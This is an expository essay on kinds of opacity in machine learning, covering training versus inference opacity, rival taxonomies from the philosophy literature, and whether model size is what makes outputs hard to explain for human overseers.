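# Kinds of opacity in machine learning and what they mean for oversight

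## How a network is trained and used, and what an overseer may ask about it

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules. A programmer who wants a spam filter could list suspicious words by hand. With machine learning, the programmer collects messages that people have already sorted, and an algorithm uses them to produce a function that sorts new ones. The best-known programs of this kind are neural networks, which are now used to write software, read medical scans and hold conversations. They are opaque, often even to the people who build them. Opacity means that a particular group of people cannot answer a particular question about a system with the access and time they have. The question may be how the training data produced the network, or why the finished network gives a certain output for a certain input.

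Opacity matters to the people who oversee an AI system, meaning those who approve, examine, correct or stop it and are accountable for doing so. What they can find out depends on how a network works, and the basic mechanics are simpler than people often assume.

### From input to output

A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and gives out another list, such as a probability for each possible label. In between are layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed "activation function". A common one, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative sums into zero. The weights are the network's parameters. (Most networks also add a constant in each neuron, which counts as a parameter too.)

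Suppose a network has two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output, and its inputs are 3 and 1. The upper neuron has weights 1 and −2, so its sum is 3 − 2 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The lower neuron has weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −3 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output weights are 2 and 5, so the output is 2·1 + 5·0 = 2. This calculation is called the forward pass, and using a trained network means running it. A language model runs it again for each word, or piece of a word, that it produces.

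That network has six parameters, while a small language model from the experiments in *One Model, Two Paths* (2026) has 133,830,912. Reading them aloud at one per second, day and night, would take more than four years.

### Training

Nobody picks these numbers by hand. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, and for this it needs a measure of error, the loss. The squared loss, for instance, is the square of the difference between the network's answer and the right one. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the procedure for the case in which every training example comes with its correct answer. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The algorithm then moves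 every weight a little in the opposite direction:

w ← w − ε·∇L(w; batch)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate ε is a small number that scales the step. The batch is the group of training examples over which the algorithm averages the loss for this step. The next step starts from the new weights and uses the next batch.

A model with a single weight can illustrate the rule. Suppose it predicts w·x, that w is 0.5, and that the first example has x = 2 with a correct answer of 3. The prediction is 1 and the squared loss is 4. The gradient of (3 − 2w)² is −4·(3 − 2w), or −8. With ε = 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, the prediction rises to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. A second example, with x = 1 and a correct answer of 1, then lowers the weight to 1.24. The same two examples in reverse order would have left it at 1.32.

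In a network with more than one weight, the gradient entry for each weight depends on the current values of the others, so every change to a weight can alter the next change to all the rest. Stein and Raidl call this feedback. The small language model above went through 32,768 updates, each using a batch of 32 stretches of text. Across those updates there were up to 4.4 trillion individual changes to a weight, which would take about 139,000 years to read aloud at one per second.

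The algorithm may go through the data many times or only once. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes one long run, which used 20,000 demonstrations to train a controller for a simulated or real household robot. The run took 200,000 steps, with 480 samples per batch at first and 2,048 later, and amounted to roughly one pass over 211 million video frames. It started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) of the previous year's model rather than from random weights. The training procedure was not fixed in advance, and during part of the run the team tried out new settings and changes to the model, went back to saved checkpoints, and kept what worked.

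Chance enters training mainly through the starting weights, which the algorithm draws from a probability distribution, and through the order of the examples. Computers generate these "random" choices by formula from an initial number, the random seed, so the same seed gives the same choices. In *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of openly released language models, a seed fixes the order of the training text and the batch size fixes how much of it a run reads at each step, so all runs read the same text at any given step. How the starting weights are drawn can matter a great deal. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which a network learned a classification task under one scheme but failed to settle on any solution under another.

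After training the network, researchers test it on examples they held back, called the test set. If it does badly, they change the settings and train again. The released model may therefore be the one they kept after several attempts.

### Two models that can be worked out by hand

Two older kinds of machine learning model, the decision tree and the Naive Bayes classifier, are usually considered transparent. A toy spam filter shows why. Suppose people have sorted eight emails as follows.

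| Link in the email? | Sender | Spam | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unknown | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | Known | 0 | 1 |
| No | Unknown | 0 | 2 |
| No | Known | 0 | 2 |

A decision tree classifies something through a series of questions. One simple way to build it is to start with the question that leaves the fewest mistakes when each branch predicts its most common label. Asking about the link leaves one mistake, because four emails have links and three of those are spam. Asking about the sender leaves two, because five emails come from unknown senders and two of those are legitimate. So the link question goes first. Every email without a link is legitimate, and among those with a link, the sender separates spam from legitimate email. The finished tree classifies an email as spam if it has a link and an unknown sender, and as legitimate otherwise.

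Naive Bayes scores each class by multiplying proportions. It is called "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent within each class. For a new email with a link and an unknown sender, the score for spam is the share of emails in the data that are spam (3/8), times the share of spam that has a link (3/3), times the share of spam that comes from unknown senders (3/3), which gives 0.375. The score for legitimate mail is 5/8 · 1/5 · 2/5 = 0.05. The model's probability that the email is spam is therefore 0.375 / 0.425, or about 88%.

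Anyone with the table can explain in a minute why either filter blocked the email and where the filter came from. For example, the 1/5 is there because one of the five legitimate emails had a link. The order of the emails doesn't affect the counts. Beisbart and Räz (2022) reach the same judgement about decision trees in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature. They say people can understand both how the algorithm builds the trees and how the trees predict, at least when the trees are small.

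### Why printing the numbers is not enough

Anyone who has a neural network's file can print every weight and every intermediate result. The philosopher Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that networks are "fully transparent" in this mathematical sense. But they lack a translation into the terms of the subject they deal with. The tree above contains a question about the sender, whereas the −2 in the six-parameter network does not stand for anything in particular, and its effect on the answer depends on the weights around it.

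The philosophical discussion of this problem began with computer simulations, before neural networks became common. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and produces a mountain of tape, in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements. Which elements are relevant can vary from person to person. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof spelled out that another finds trivial.

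On this definition, a program can be opaque to one person and not to another, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the program. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who traced opacity to scale and complexity, to a lack of technical training, and to corporate or state secrecy. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders can't inspect it because a company owns it, although its documentation suggests that the model is not especially complicated. A court order could remove that kind of opacity, but it would do much less to help someone understand a network with 133 million weights.

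Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks Humphreys's definition does not settle a central point, namely what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large, such as the solution of the equations for one moment of simulated time, there are few of them and scientists can know them. If they are as small as single additions, hardly anyone would call each one relevant. The same difficulty arises for a forward pass, which can be counted as one step or many billions.

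Beisbart also doubts that knowing the elements would be enough. He imagines a "super-scientist", Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that some variable rose above 1 at a certain step, but she may not grasp that it did so *because* of the values a step earlier, and she may be unable to say what would have happened had one of them been different. So Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that average scientists who have just built and run it find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding here includes being able to say how the outcome would change if the set-up changed a little. In one of his examples, a climate model predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, but its users could not easily say what the figure would have been had the model treated clouds differently. They could run the model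 again, but that takes computing time they may not have, which Beisbart counts as part of the difficulty.

Susan is in much the same position as someone with a complete printout of a network, and Beisbart's account is better on this point.

He is less convincing when he objects that tying relevance to a person's own projects makes opacity depend on arbitrary interests. An overseer's job determines what they need to ask, so the question isn't arbitrary. For example, a judge who reviews a refused loan has to consider why the bank refused it.

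Opacity also depends on the time available. Beisbart and Räz apply this idea to neural networks and hold that people cannot follow, within reasonable time, either the computations of training or those that lead from an input to an output. According to the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a language model's output as it appears, and they might not be able to afterwards either. How much time is reasonable depends on the task. An operator who must decide whether to halt a system may have seconds, while a public inquiry may have a year. More time would not necessarily be enough, though. Beisbart's later chapter, *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026), argues that Humphreys's kind of opacity is only part of the problem with machine learning. Researchers also lack informative descriptions of their models at a higher level than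 the single computation, of the kind that "temperature" provides for Weinberg's water.

### Four tasks of oversight

Since opacity depends on who is asking and what they need to know, it helps to be definite about the work that overseers do.

*Approving a training run* happens before or during training. A manager, safety team or regulator reviews the proposed data, network design and settings, and decides whether the run should go ahead. In a run like the household robot's, someone also has to decide whether to accept changes along the way.

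Evaluators and auditors *examine a finished model*. They have its trained parameters, or can at least send it inputs. They must judge whether it is fit for release, which includes judging how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

*Reviewing a single decision* starts from one input and one output, such as a loan application and its refusal. The reviewer wants to know why the model gave that output and whether the decision should stand. Beisbart and Räz point to the 2016 text of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". They think the person affected mostly wants the reasons that would justify the decision, which doesn't require a full account of how the model works.

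*Investigating an incident* means finding out what the system did and whether the fault lay in the data, the training, the finished model or the way people used it. The investigator then has to say what would keep a similar incident from happening again.

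## Training opacity and inference opacity

The tasks of oversight lead to different sorts of question. Someone investigating an incident may need to know what the training data did to a network's parameters, whereas someone reviewing a refused loan needs to know what the finished parameters did with the application. In 2023 Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, defined a separate kind of opacity for each question. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), which deals with models that their developers keep updating, quotes both definitions. A deep neural network, meaning one with several layers, shows *training opacity* when "expert humans cannot, upon inspection, say how, in general," its parameters came out of its training data. It shows *inference opacity* when such experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general a given input x leads it to predict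 the output y. ("Inference" is simply the engineers' word for running a trained model.)

The definitions are worded nearly the same, but the experts are trying to explain different things. Training opacity concerns a process that may have taken months and is over by the time anyone uses the model. Inference opacity concerns what happens between an input and an output while the parameters stay fixed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* calls inference opacity "static and atemporal" because it concerns one version of a model at one moment, regardless of earlier versions.

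### Two explanations of one diagnosis

Søgaard illustrates the two kinds of opacity with two ways a doctor might explain a cancer diagnosis to a patient. The doctor can point to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour, or say from experience that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. If a network that reads x-rays is inference-opaque, nobody can point to the patch that led to its answer, and if it is training-opaque, nobody can name the earlier scans whose use in training led it to answer that way.

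A critic would also check each explanation differently. A colleague can look at the patch and decide it is only the shadow of a rib. To check the appeal to experience, the colleague would ask how many earlier patients there were and whether they resembled this one.

The comparison is loose. A doctor's explanation to a patient justifies the diagnosis but may not describe what produced it. The doctor may have decided based on the patient's cough and noticed the patch afterwards. Søgaard's definitions concern what produced the output, so a plausible explanation of the scan would not remove inference opacity unless it also described what the network did. Similarly, an earlier case that resembles the present one may not have influenced the output. When gradient descent with a squared loss reaches an example that the model already gets exactly right, the gradient is zero and the weights do not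 change. A training scan almost identical to the patient's may therefore have had no effect on the network, because the network had already learned the same thing from other scans.

A longer example of Søgaard's shows why an investigator may need both explanations. Mary, a doctor, has seen many patients with sleep apnea, and by coincidence all of them had bushy eyebrows. Eric comes to her because his breathing at night is shallow and infrequent. He also has bushy eyebrows, which she keeps looking at, and she diagnoses sleep apnea. Eric complains to the health authorities. If they could establish only that the eyebrows swayed her, they would know that Eric needs a new examination, but not how Mary picked up the habit or whether she has others like it. If they had only her old case files, they would discover the coincidence and could guess at its effect, but they could not tell whether it decided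 Eric's case, since his breathing alone might have led her to the same diagnosis.

Søgaard uses Mary to argue that a human doctor is more opaque than a network. Anyone with a network's file can print its computations, but nobody can print Mary's, and she may have forgotten the faces of her earlier patients. He seems right about access. It is less obvious that a printout of millions of numbers would be more useful to the health authorities than an interview with Mary, even granting Søgaard's point that people often misreport their own reasons.

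### Which experts, and what they may inspect

The definitions contain three qualifiers, "expert humans", "upon inspection" and "in general", and a good deal depends on how one reads them.

By requiring experts, Søgaard leaves out opacity that arises only because someone, such as a patient or a judge, never studied machine learning. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) suggest an objection to this requirement in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, where they call the description of networks as black boxes "inappropriate at best". They argue that people know the structure of these systems, because people designed and built them, and also know what the systems are for. If this were the knowledge that mattered, every network would be transparent to its makers. But designers choose the number of layers, the activation function and the training procedure, not the weights. Duede attributes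 the difficulty to this, saying that the network's algorithm develops "autonomously during training". Someone could know the design of a six-parameter network perfectly without knowing that one of its weights is −2, or what follows from that.

Whether a model is opaque also depends on the experts' field. Facchini and Termine (2022), in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, hold that the meaning of opacity depends on the context and on the purposes and characteristics of a system's users. They report that neuroscientists who study human vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than models made of explicit rules, because a network also shows how something that works roughly like a brain could perform the task. Søgaard evidently has machine learning specialists in mind. A hospital or a bank may not employ any, so a model that isn't opaque by his definitions can still be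 opaque to everyone who works with it.

"Upon inspection" is the vaguest of the three. Almost any long program is opaque if experts may only read through the weights, but far fewer are if they may run the model as often as they like, build tools and spend a year on it. The definitions contain no time limit. Schliesser (2026) includes one in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, which suits an operator who has to act, but it would be a mistake to require experts to keep pace with the machine. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, as Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, but people can understand it immediately afterwards.

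The main uncertainty about training opacity is whether the experts may inspect the records of the training run. Søgaard counts even a network with two weights as training-opaque, because developers either do not store the order of the data or delete it once training ends. He later remarks that what led a network to its final form is inaccessible in the absence of the training history, "but not in its presence". On his account, then, a company could remove some training opacity by keeping a log, although how much a log would explain is a separate dispute.

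"In general" allows for exceptions, so a network may be inference-opaque even though experts have a good explanation of one particular output. For example, a ReLU network of any size turns a row of zeros into zeros if its neurons add no constants. That output is easy to explain, but it doesn't make a giant network transparent. An overseer who reviews a single refused loan needs an explanation of that refusal, which inference opacity makes less likely but doesn't rule out. An evaluator who must judge how the model will behave on untried inputs needs a general explanation.

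The same qualifier causes more trouble in the definition of training opacity, because the question of how training produces parameters from data has a general answer. Duede and Davey (2024) explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and that students often write programs that do this in their first machine learning course. They conclude that the procedure for training a network is transparent and that only the trained network is opaque.

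Søgaard is asking a narrower question, so this only appears to contradict him. Someone can know the update rule without knowing which examples pushed a certain weight up to 1.24, just as a person can know the rules of chess without being able to say how the pieces on a board reached their present squares. Training opacity has to mean that experts cannot say how the particular training data led to the particular weight values, since otherwise the term would apply to hardly any network.

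Søgaard applies the definition to one weight at a time. A model does not have training opacity if experts can explain any single parameter from the data, even when there are too many parameters for anyone to predict the whole set. He is stricter about inference, where experts must explain the output as a whole, not just one step in producing it.

### Identical weights with different histories

Søgaard argues that inference opacity does not depend on a model's history, even though training produces the weights that experts find so hard to explain. Suppose network A starts from random weights and reaches its final weights after some number of training examples. With tremendous luck, the random draw that supplied A's starting weights could have supplied its final weights instead. Call the network produced by that draw B. B has never seen any data, but it has the same weights as A, so the two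 must be equally hard to explain. A's training therefore cannot be what makes its outputs opaque.

One premise here is that the draw could produce those weights. Søgaard describes the probability as "low, but nonzero", which understates how low it is. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits and every pattern of bits is equally likely, the chance of drawing a given six-parameter network is one in 2⁹⁶, or about one in 8 × 10²⁸. For the small language model, with its about 133 million weights, it is one in a number with roughly 645 million digits. The probability may also be zero. Many schemes draw the starting weights from a narrow range around zero, and if training has pushed even one weight out of that range, no draw can match the result. Computers also derive these draws from a seed. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2⁶⁴ different starting networks, and a given trained network is almost certainly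 not among them.

None of this weakens Søgaard's argument much, because it doesn't depend on the lottery. It requires only that the same weights could have had a different history. A different training procedure might have reached them from different data, or someone might have typed them in by accident.

The premise that A and B are equally hard to explain depends on what an explanation must include. A and B compute the same output from every input through the same intermediate sums, so any true account of how A gets from x to y is also true of B. If an explanation of an output only has to describe this computation, the histories of A and B are irrelevant to it.

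However, an expert trying to explain A may have an advantage over one trying to explain B. Suppose A learned from chest x-rays. An expert who knows this can run images of tumours, ribs and pacemakers through the network and watch which neurons respond. B would respond in the same way, but an expert who took B for a file of random numbers would have no reason to try x-rays or any other input. On Beisbart's account of opacity as difficulty, B could well be more opaque than A. Stein and Raidl likewise expect that understanding the learning process better would help with analysing predictions, since learning directly produces the prediction function.

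Søgaard could answer that his definition covers only what experts can say upon inspection, and that knowing where a file came from is not the same as inspecting it. This saves the premise, but it leaves out what investigators know about the training data. Real investigators do use that knowledge, and it would be odd to ask them not to.

Once the weights are fixed, the training history makes no further difference to the computation that experts have to explain. But training has a large effect on what the weights are. A run that went badly wrong might drive every weight to zero, and anybody could then explain the network's outputs, however large the network. More ordinary runs presumably also differ in how well people can understand the weights they produce. An overseer can therefore infer from Søgaard's argument that training choices affect inference opacity only through the weights, but not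 that those choices are irrelevant to it.

A and B do clearly differ in training opacity. If someone asks how B's parameters came from its training data, an expert can immediately answer that B had no training data.

### Four cases

If the two kinds of opacity are independent, some models should have one without the other. Søgaard's discussion includes examples, although he does not present them side by side.

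A small decision tree, such as the toy spam filter, has neither kind.

A Naive Bayes classifier with a million or a billion parameters has only inference opacity. A clerk with the data could still recompute any of its parameters by counting, but its outputs can be hard to explain. Suppose a long message has 10,000 relevant features, of which 6,000 each multiply the odds of spam by 1.001 and 4,000 each divide them by 1.001. Starting from even odds, the classifier puts the probability of spam at 88%. No small group of words accounts for this result, and the only complete explanation is the list of all 10,000 factors.

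A perceptron with two weights can have training opacity without inference opacity. A perceptron is a single artificial neuron that gives one of two answers, depending on whether the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. With weights 2 and −1 and a threshold of 0, it answers "yes" whenever twice the first input is greater than the second, and this rule fully explains its answers. It is much harder to explain how training produced those weights. Thousands or millions of examples may have acted on each weight, some of them several times, and the final values can depend on the order of the examples. Even 20 examples, each used once, can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

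| Model | Can experts say how the data led to the parameters? | Can experts say why an input leads to an output? | Kind of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Enormous Naive Bayes model | Yes, for any parameter they pick | No | Inference only |
| Two-weight perceptron | No, unless someone recorded the order of the data | Yes | Training only |
| Large language model | No | No | Both |

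Whether the two kinds of opacity are independent depends mostly on the middle rows, and both rows are open to challenge. For the perceptron, a complete record of the run would let anyone repeat the calculation, so one could ask whether the model itself is opaque or the developers were careless. For Naive Bayes, a critic could object to a double standard, since explaining the parameters one at a time is treated as enough but explaining the factors in an output one at a time is not. Søgaard's stricter treatment of outputs seems defensible to the extent that an output is a single result that depends on all the factors together. Each Naive Bayes parameter depends only on its own count, so explaining the parameters individually leaves nothing out.

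### Missing records, unknown methods and puzzling runs

Several other writers have divided opacity in different ways, and most of their divisions cut across Søgaard's.

Burrell classifies opacity by its source (secrecy, technical illiteracy or complexity), whereas Søgaard classifies it by the question that somebody cannot answer. His definitions are about experts, so they exclude technical illiteracy, but they do not distinguish secrecy from complexity. This is a weakness for training opacity. An outside auditor may be unable to say how a model's parameters came about because the developer will not release the data, because nobody kept a record of the batches, or because the auditor has all this information and still cannot make sense of it. Only the last difficulty would remain if the developer kept full records and released them.

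Facchini and Termine, who examine the data in more detail, use the term *access opacity* for cases in which people cannot locate the relevant elements of a system or say what role they play. They apply it separately to the training sample, the "training engine" (the procedures by which the system learns) and the learned model. A training sample can be opaque because its owners withhold it, or because it is too big and varied for anyone to check. Some systems learn in an open environment, such as the web or a public road, where it is practically impossible to work out afterwards which data influenced them. Developers may also have converted the data into a format that nobody can read or convert back. In any of these situations, an expert could not say how the parameters resulted from the data, even if the learning procedure were as simple as counting.

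Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency, and opacity is the lack of any of them. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, *structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and *run transparency* is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Functional transparency can also be lost without machine learning. People write every line of a climate model, for example, but the programmers who maintain it add patches that make it work and have no theoretical motivation, until nobody can say exactly which algorithm the whole model follows.

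A very long computation, however, can be functionally transparent. Duede and Davey use the example of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a program that checked 1,834 graphs and ran for more than a month. No mathematician can go through all its steps. Yet Appel and Haken could in principle say, at any point, which graph the program was examining and by what method, because it did what they would have done themselves. If a neural network had instead learned to recognise graphs of this kind and had never made a mistake in tests, mathematicians might be able to say which graph it was working on, but not how it was evaluating the graph.

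Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that is learned. She uses "functional transparency" for knowledge of either and encourages finer distinctions where they are useful. Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity is one of these, and he regards both kinds as functional. That classification is doubtful for training opacity. An expert who knows the update rule and lacks only the order of the batches still knows which algorithm the training program carried out. The missing fact concerns the input on one occasion, which is a matter of run transparency. Søgaard's definition therefore does not separate ignorance of the method from ignorance of the particular run, which a developer would have to remedy in different ways.

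Someone may know both the method and the run and still find the run puzzling. Stein and Raidl's wider notion of *learning opacity* covers this case. They define it as a lack of understanding of the dynamical phenomena that appear as a network's weights change during training. These include the exact path of each weight and coarser matters, such as how fast a run settles down or what kind of minimum of the loss it reaches. One of their examples is "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new data long after it has mastered the training data. Søgaard's definition concerns which examples produced which weights, so it does not cover the question of why grokking happens. Stein and Raidl also maintain that even designers with full access to the learning process may fail to understand it, so learning opacity cannot simply be a shortage of records.

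### What the model has to do with the world

Doboszewski and Elder summarise a similar distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge, in which *how-opacity* concerns how a deep network learns and *what-opacity* concerns what it learns. How-opacity is close to Søgaard's training opacity. What-opacity differs from inference opacity because it concerns the patterns in the data that a network has come to rely on more than the calculation that leads from one input to one output.

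Boge illustrates this with a particle physics experiment by Chang and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise simulated collisions involving a hypothetical new particle. They then reweighted the data so that a chosen physical quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how far performance fell. For one version of the particle, removing just the information about its mass was enough to destroy the network's ability to distinguish these collisions from others. For another, the network kept some of this ability until the researchers also removed the "rapidity difference", a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off. The researchers thus learned what the network had relied on without interpreting its weights. The network would still count as inference-opaque if experts could not say how it combined these quantities in a particular case.

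Boge also argues that his two kinds of opacity are independent, but for a different reason. He counts two aspects of opacity as independent if researchers can address each through its own set of variables. The physicists did not need to know how training had progressed. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, by contrast, tracked how much information a network's layers held about the inputs and the desired outputs during training, and they did not need to know what the data represented. This criterion is rather weak, because two things that researchers can study separately may still affect each other. Boge also concedes that many methods of explanation address both aspects at once.

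The exact relation between what-opacity and inference opacity is unclear. Boge thinks that only deep networks are what-opaque, whereas other large models can also be inference-opaque. Søgaard points out that if Boge is right, the two notions cannot be the same, but does not pursue the question further. Stein and Raidl use the term *prediction opacity* for not knowing which real-world patterns a trained network encodes, which is closer to Boge's notion than to Søgaard's.

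We can know which patterns a model relies on without knowing whether it should rely on them. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, therefore distinguishes an internal from an external problem of opacity. The internal problem is to verify that claims about a model accurately describe how it works, such as the claim that it would have changed its answer if a mole had looked different. The external problem is to connect the model with the phenomenon it is supposed to be about.

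Her examples are a network that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs, and one that supposedly identifies people's sexual orientation from their faces. The two networks use roughly the same method and are about equally opaque inside. But Sullivan argues that the melanoma network gives people more understanding, because strong medical evidence already links the look of a mole to cancer. The claimed connection between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have long used similar theories to justify discrimination. She thinks that the greater the harm from wrongly accepting a model, the more evidence people should require for its link to the world, and the more transparency about its inferences. Inspecting the second network's weights would not provide evidence that facial shape is related to sexual orientation.

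The external problem can arise without either of Søgaard's kinds of opacity. Facchini and Termine describe a molecular biologist who wants to understand how mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree that predicts the disease would be as opaque to this biologist as a deep network, because neither explains the mechanism. Facchini and Termine call this *link opacity* and distinguish ignorance of causes, of mechanisms and of laws. Overseers outside science face a similar difficulty. If a bank's model refuses loans to people with a certain spending pattern, a reviewer who can trace every step of the refusal still has to find out whether the pattern is related to repayment.

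Facchini and Termine's third main form, *semantic opacity*, occurs when people cannot attach a suitable meaning to the information a system stores or to the inferences it makes. The six-parameter network can be semantically opaque even though anyone can follow its arithmetic. Søgaard would say that such a small network is not inference-opaque, because an expert can see how each input leads to its output. Facchini and Termine would distinguish following a calculation from knowing what its parts mean, which makes their classification finer on this point. They regard access, link and semantic opacity as logically independent but allow that one can contribute to another. For instance, people who cannot access the relevant parts of a learned model will also have trouble interpreting them.

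Burrell's terms fall into more than one column of the table below because they concern the position of the person asking. What-opacity and prediction opacity do too, because they concern both the trained model and the patterns it has learned from the world.

| Author | About training | About the trained model | About its relation to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Søgaard | Training opacity | Inference opacity | – |
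| Burrell | Secrecy, technical illiteracy, complexity | The same three | – |
| Creel | Functional, structural and run transparency of the learning program | The same three, for the learned program | – |
| Boge | How-opacity | What-opacity | What-opacity |
| Sullivan | – | Internal opacity | External opacity |
| Facchini and Termine | Access opacity of the training sample and training engine | Access opacity of the learned model; semantic opacity | Link opacity |
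| Stein and Raidl | Learning opacity | Prediction opacity | Prediction opacity |

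## Whether size is what makes a model's outputs hard to explain

Søgaard separated training opacity from inference opacity to ask what causes each. Writers have attributed opacity to five properties that nearly all neural networks share. Networks have a great many parameters. They compute with continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no values. They are nonlinear, meaning the output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. Nobody chose in advance what their hidden units, the neurons between input and output, stand for, a property Søgaard calls *instrumentality*. And they learn incrementally, from one small batch of data after another.

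Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque and that none of the other four properties is. Engineers trying to build a more transparent network can, for example, restrict its weights to two values, but that won't help if continuity isn't what makes the network opaque.

### Adding one property at a time

To find out what makes models opaque, Søgaard takes a model that people already consider transparent, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier, adds one property in the most natural way, and asks whether the model has become opaque. If it has, the property is a sufficient condition for opacity. He rejects the reverse method, removing a property to see whether the opacity goes away, because opacity may have several causes. A book can be hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, and shortening the sentences would not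 make such a book easy.

The deciding case for size is an enormous Naive Bayes classifier, which Søgaard imagines sorting film reviews. For a 100-word review, saying that eight positive words outweigh four negative ones is a crude but usable explanation. No explanation that short works for a review in which thousands of words matter. A decision tree with a million nested questions has the same problem. One could object that most of the parameters in a big model hardly matter, so a short explanation can always be found. Søgaard replies that such an explanation sometimes exists but often doesn't.

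Continuity alone does not make a model's outputs hard to explain, because even the toy Naive Bayes filter is continuous, and its outputs are easy to explain. A decision tree that checks whether a person is above a certain height and older than 15 also uses continuous quantities, and it is clear too.

Decision trees also show that a model can be nonlinear and still easy to explain. One of Søgaard's trees gives the answer 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. No weighted sum of colour and shape can do this, since being red counts towards 1 for a cylinder and against it for a box, but the rule can be stated in one line. The ReLU function is just as easy to understand. Søgaard compares it to a simple tax system in which the rate changes at a threshold.

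On instrumentality, he points out that a tree can ask about an object's mass, which is its volume times its density, without becoming opaque. This example is too easy, because "mass" has a name and everyone knows what it means. His other example is better. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups that need not correspond to anything in the world, and people still usually count them as transparent. A shop's software might put a customer in group 3 because the customer's purchases are closest to that group's average. That explains the output even if nobody can say what group 3 *is*. (Facchini and Termine would call the group semantically opaque, but that is a different complaint.)

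Incremental training can cause training opacity, but Søgaard's argument about identical weights with different histories implies that the way a model learned cannot by itself make its outputs opaque. He adds that small random forests, which combine the votes of multiple decision trees, remain easy to follow even when they are trained incrementally, on data as it arrives.

Søgaard based these verdicts on his own judgement and did not test how many of the modified models' outputs experts could explain. That hardly matters for most of his examples, because few people would dispute his verdicts, but it matters more for size, where the change from transparent to opaque is gradual and he doesn't say where it happens.

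### All five properties at once

Søgaard gives two replies to the objection that he treats each property in isolation, when neural networks may be opaque because they have all five together.

One reply is that many networks don't have all five properties. Some omit nonlinear activation functions, and others use binary weights. All the networks that matter are large, instrumental and incremental, but so are some models that people usually regard as transparent, such as random forests that learn from a stream of data. His other reply is that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, however instrumental it was and however incrementally it learned. He therefore proposes what he calls a bold empirical hypothesis, that no small models are inference-opaque. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only sufficient cause.

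The reply about missing properties shows that a network can be opaque without having all five, but not that the combination is harmless. Two medicines that are safe separately can be dangerous together, and testing each one alone would never reveal the danger. To find out whether nonlinearity makes size a bigger obstacle to explanation, one would have to compare two models of the same size, only one of which is linear.

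Søgaard imagines a critic who understands one ReLU but not a long sequence of them. He works through a sequence of two ReLU-like rules. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone, and the second turns the result, y, into 4y + 3 if y is above 15. Together they leave only three cases to remember: x stays as it is up to 15, becomes 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and becomes 12x + 19 above that. He grants that a much longer sequence would be hard to follow, but it would also be a larger model, so the difficulty still comes from size.

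The number of cases can grow much faster than the number of parameters. For example, suppose a rule folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its original length. It doubles any number below one half and replaces any other number with twice its distance from 1, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. Two ReLU neurons can carry out one fold. A network that folds twenty times needs 120 parameters, and its graph consists of 1,048,576 straight pieces. Without the ReLUs, the same 120 parameters would give one straight line. Nonlinearity may not be enough to make a small model opaque, but it greatly increases how complicated a model of a given size can be.

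### Linear models that nobody can take in at once

The philosopher John Zerilli (2022) gives linearity a bigger role. He calls a model *fathomable* if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once", which he thinks is possible when it is linear and has few inputs. He considers a linear model with many inputs unfathomable but still *intelligible*, because people can inspect it piece by piece. He thinks deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible.

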